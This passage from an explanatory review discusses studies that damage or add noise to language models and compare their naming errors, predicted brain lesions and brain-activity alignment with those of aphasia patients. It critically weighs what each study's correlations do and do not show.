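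LLaVA chooses among words, so it can confuse related meanings as patients do, but it writes tokens and has no stage that assembles speech sounds. The researchers therefore predicted that errors that depend on sound, such as "mat" for "cat", would occur on different pictures in patients and in the model. For each type of response, the table shows the rank correlation between patients and model across the 175 pictures. Apart from "dog" and "mat", the examples are invented.

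| Response to a picture of a cat | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | cat | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | lamp | 0.44 |
| No response | | 0.42 |
| Related in meaning and sound | rat | 0.41 |
| Nonword close to the target | cag | 0.35 |
| Related in meaning | dog | 0.32 |
| Related in sound | mat | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the target | flommer | 0.08 |

The last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had predicted both of these failures and four of the matches, but had made no prediction about no-response or nonword errors.

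The result suggests that sound-related errors depend on information the model lacks. Yang and colleagues also take it as independent evidence that people produce words in two separable stages, first selecting a word by meaning and then assembling its sounds. That goes too far, because a single human process that used meaning and sound together would also make errors that a model without sounds couldn't predict.

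The six matches may also have a simpler cause. Some pictures, such as the stethoscope and the microscope, are hard for both the patients and the model, and hard pictures lead to many kinds of error. Yang and colleagues explain the nonword errors by this shared difficulty. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between pictures. Leaving aside failures to respond, the patients' most frequent type of error on a picture never matched the model's.

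Four smaller models with seven billion parameters each also did poorly on many of the same pictures, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct answers. Yang and colleagues caution that they ran these models with different software, so the lower correlations can't be attributed to size alone. They nevertheless conclude that a model needs about 13 billion parameters to show the full pattern, which these runs don't establish.

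### From damaged models to conclusions about brains

A damaged model is most useful for refuting a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. Plaut's network is a counterexample to the claim that opposite deficits in two abilities require a separate module for each. If the symptom clusters of human aphasia followed from the nature of language, damaged language models should show them too, but Roll and colleagues found almost none. This refutation is weaker, because damaging the models differently might still produce the clusters.

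Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to link disturbances in a language model to damage in specific brain regions. They used data from stroke patients to build a statistical model that predicts, from the kinds of errors people make, which of 24 brain regions are damaged. They then gave it the errors a language model made when its weights were disturbed, and it predicted a brain lesion for each disturbance. In 67% of the conditions for picture naming and 68% of those for sentence completion, the predicted lesion was more similar to the real lesions of the five patients whose errors best matched the language model's than to those of randomly chosen patients, compared with about 50% expected by chance. On average, the correlation was higher for the matched patients by 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for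 sentence completion.

The statistical model receives only the percentage of each type of error from the language model. Identical made-up percentages would yield the same predicted lesion, and patients with similar errors would probably match it just as well. The test therefore mainly confirms that similar errors go with similar lesions in people. It doesn't show that the disturbed layer has the same function as the brain region it maps to.

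In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how damaging language models affects how well they predict human brain activity. They used existing recordings from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French, who had listened to a story in their own language. The researchers predicted the recorded activity from the internal states of six language models, then zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most across all three languages. The correlation between predicted and measured activity fell by 60%.

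That lesion nearly destroyed the models' language ability. In one of them, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, worse than if the model gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A model in that state would probably predict brain activity badly whatever the missing weights did. Lesions to the weights that mattered most for a single language left the models working and weakened predictions mainly for that language's native speakers, so they are better evidence that part of the match between model and brain is specific to a language. But these lesions still only identify which weights the prediction needs, because they change the models and leave the brains intact.

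Recovery is harder to model. Yang and colleagues tested whether patients who named more pictures over time came to resemble a model with less noise. Among 68 patients with at least four sessions, the two trends were not significantly related. The patients improved only modestly during the study, so comparing people soon after a stroke and years later might still reveal a relation. They also point out that noise disturbs the signals in a fixed model, while recovery changes the system itself.
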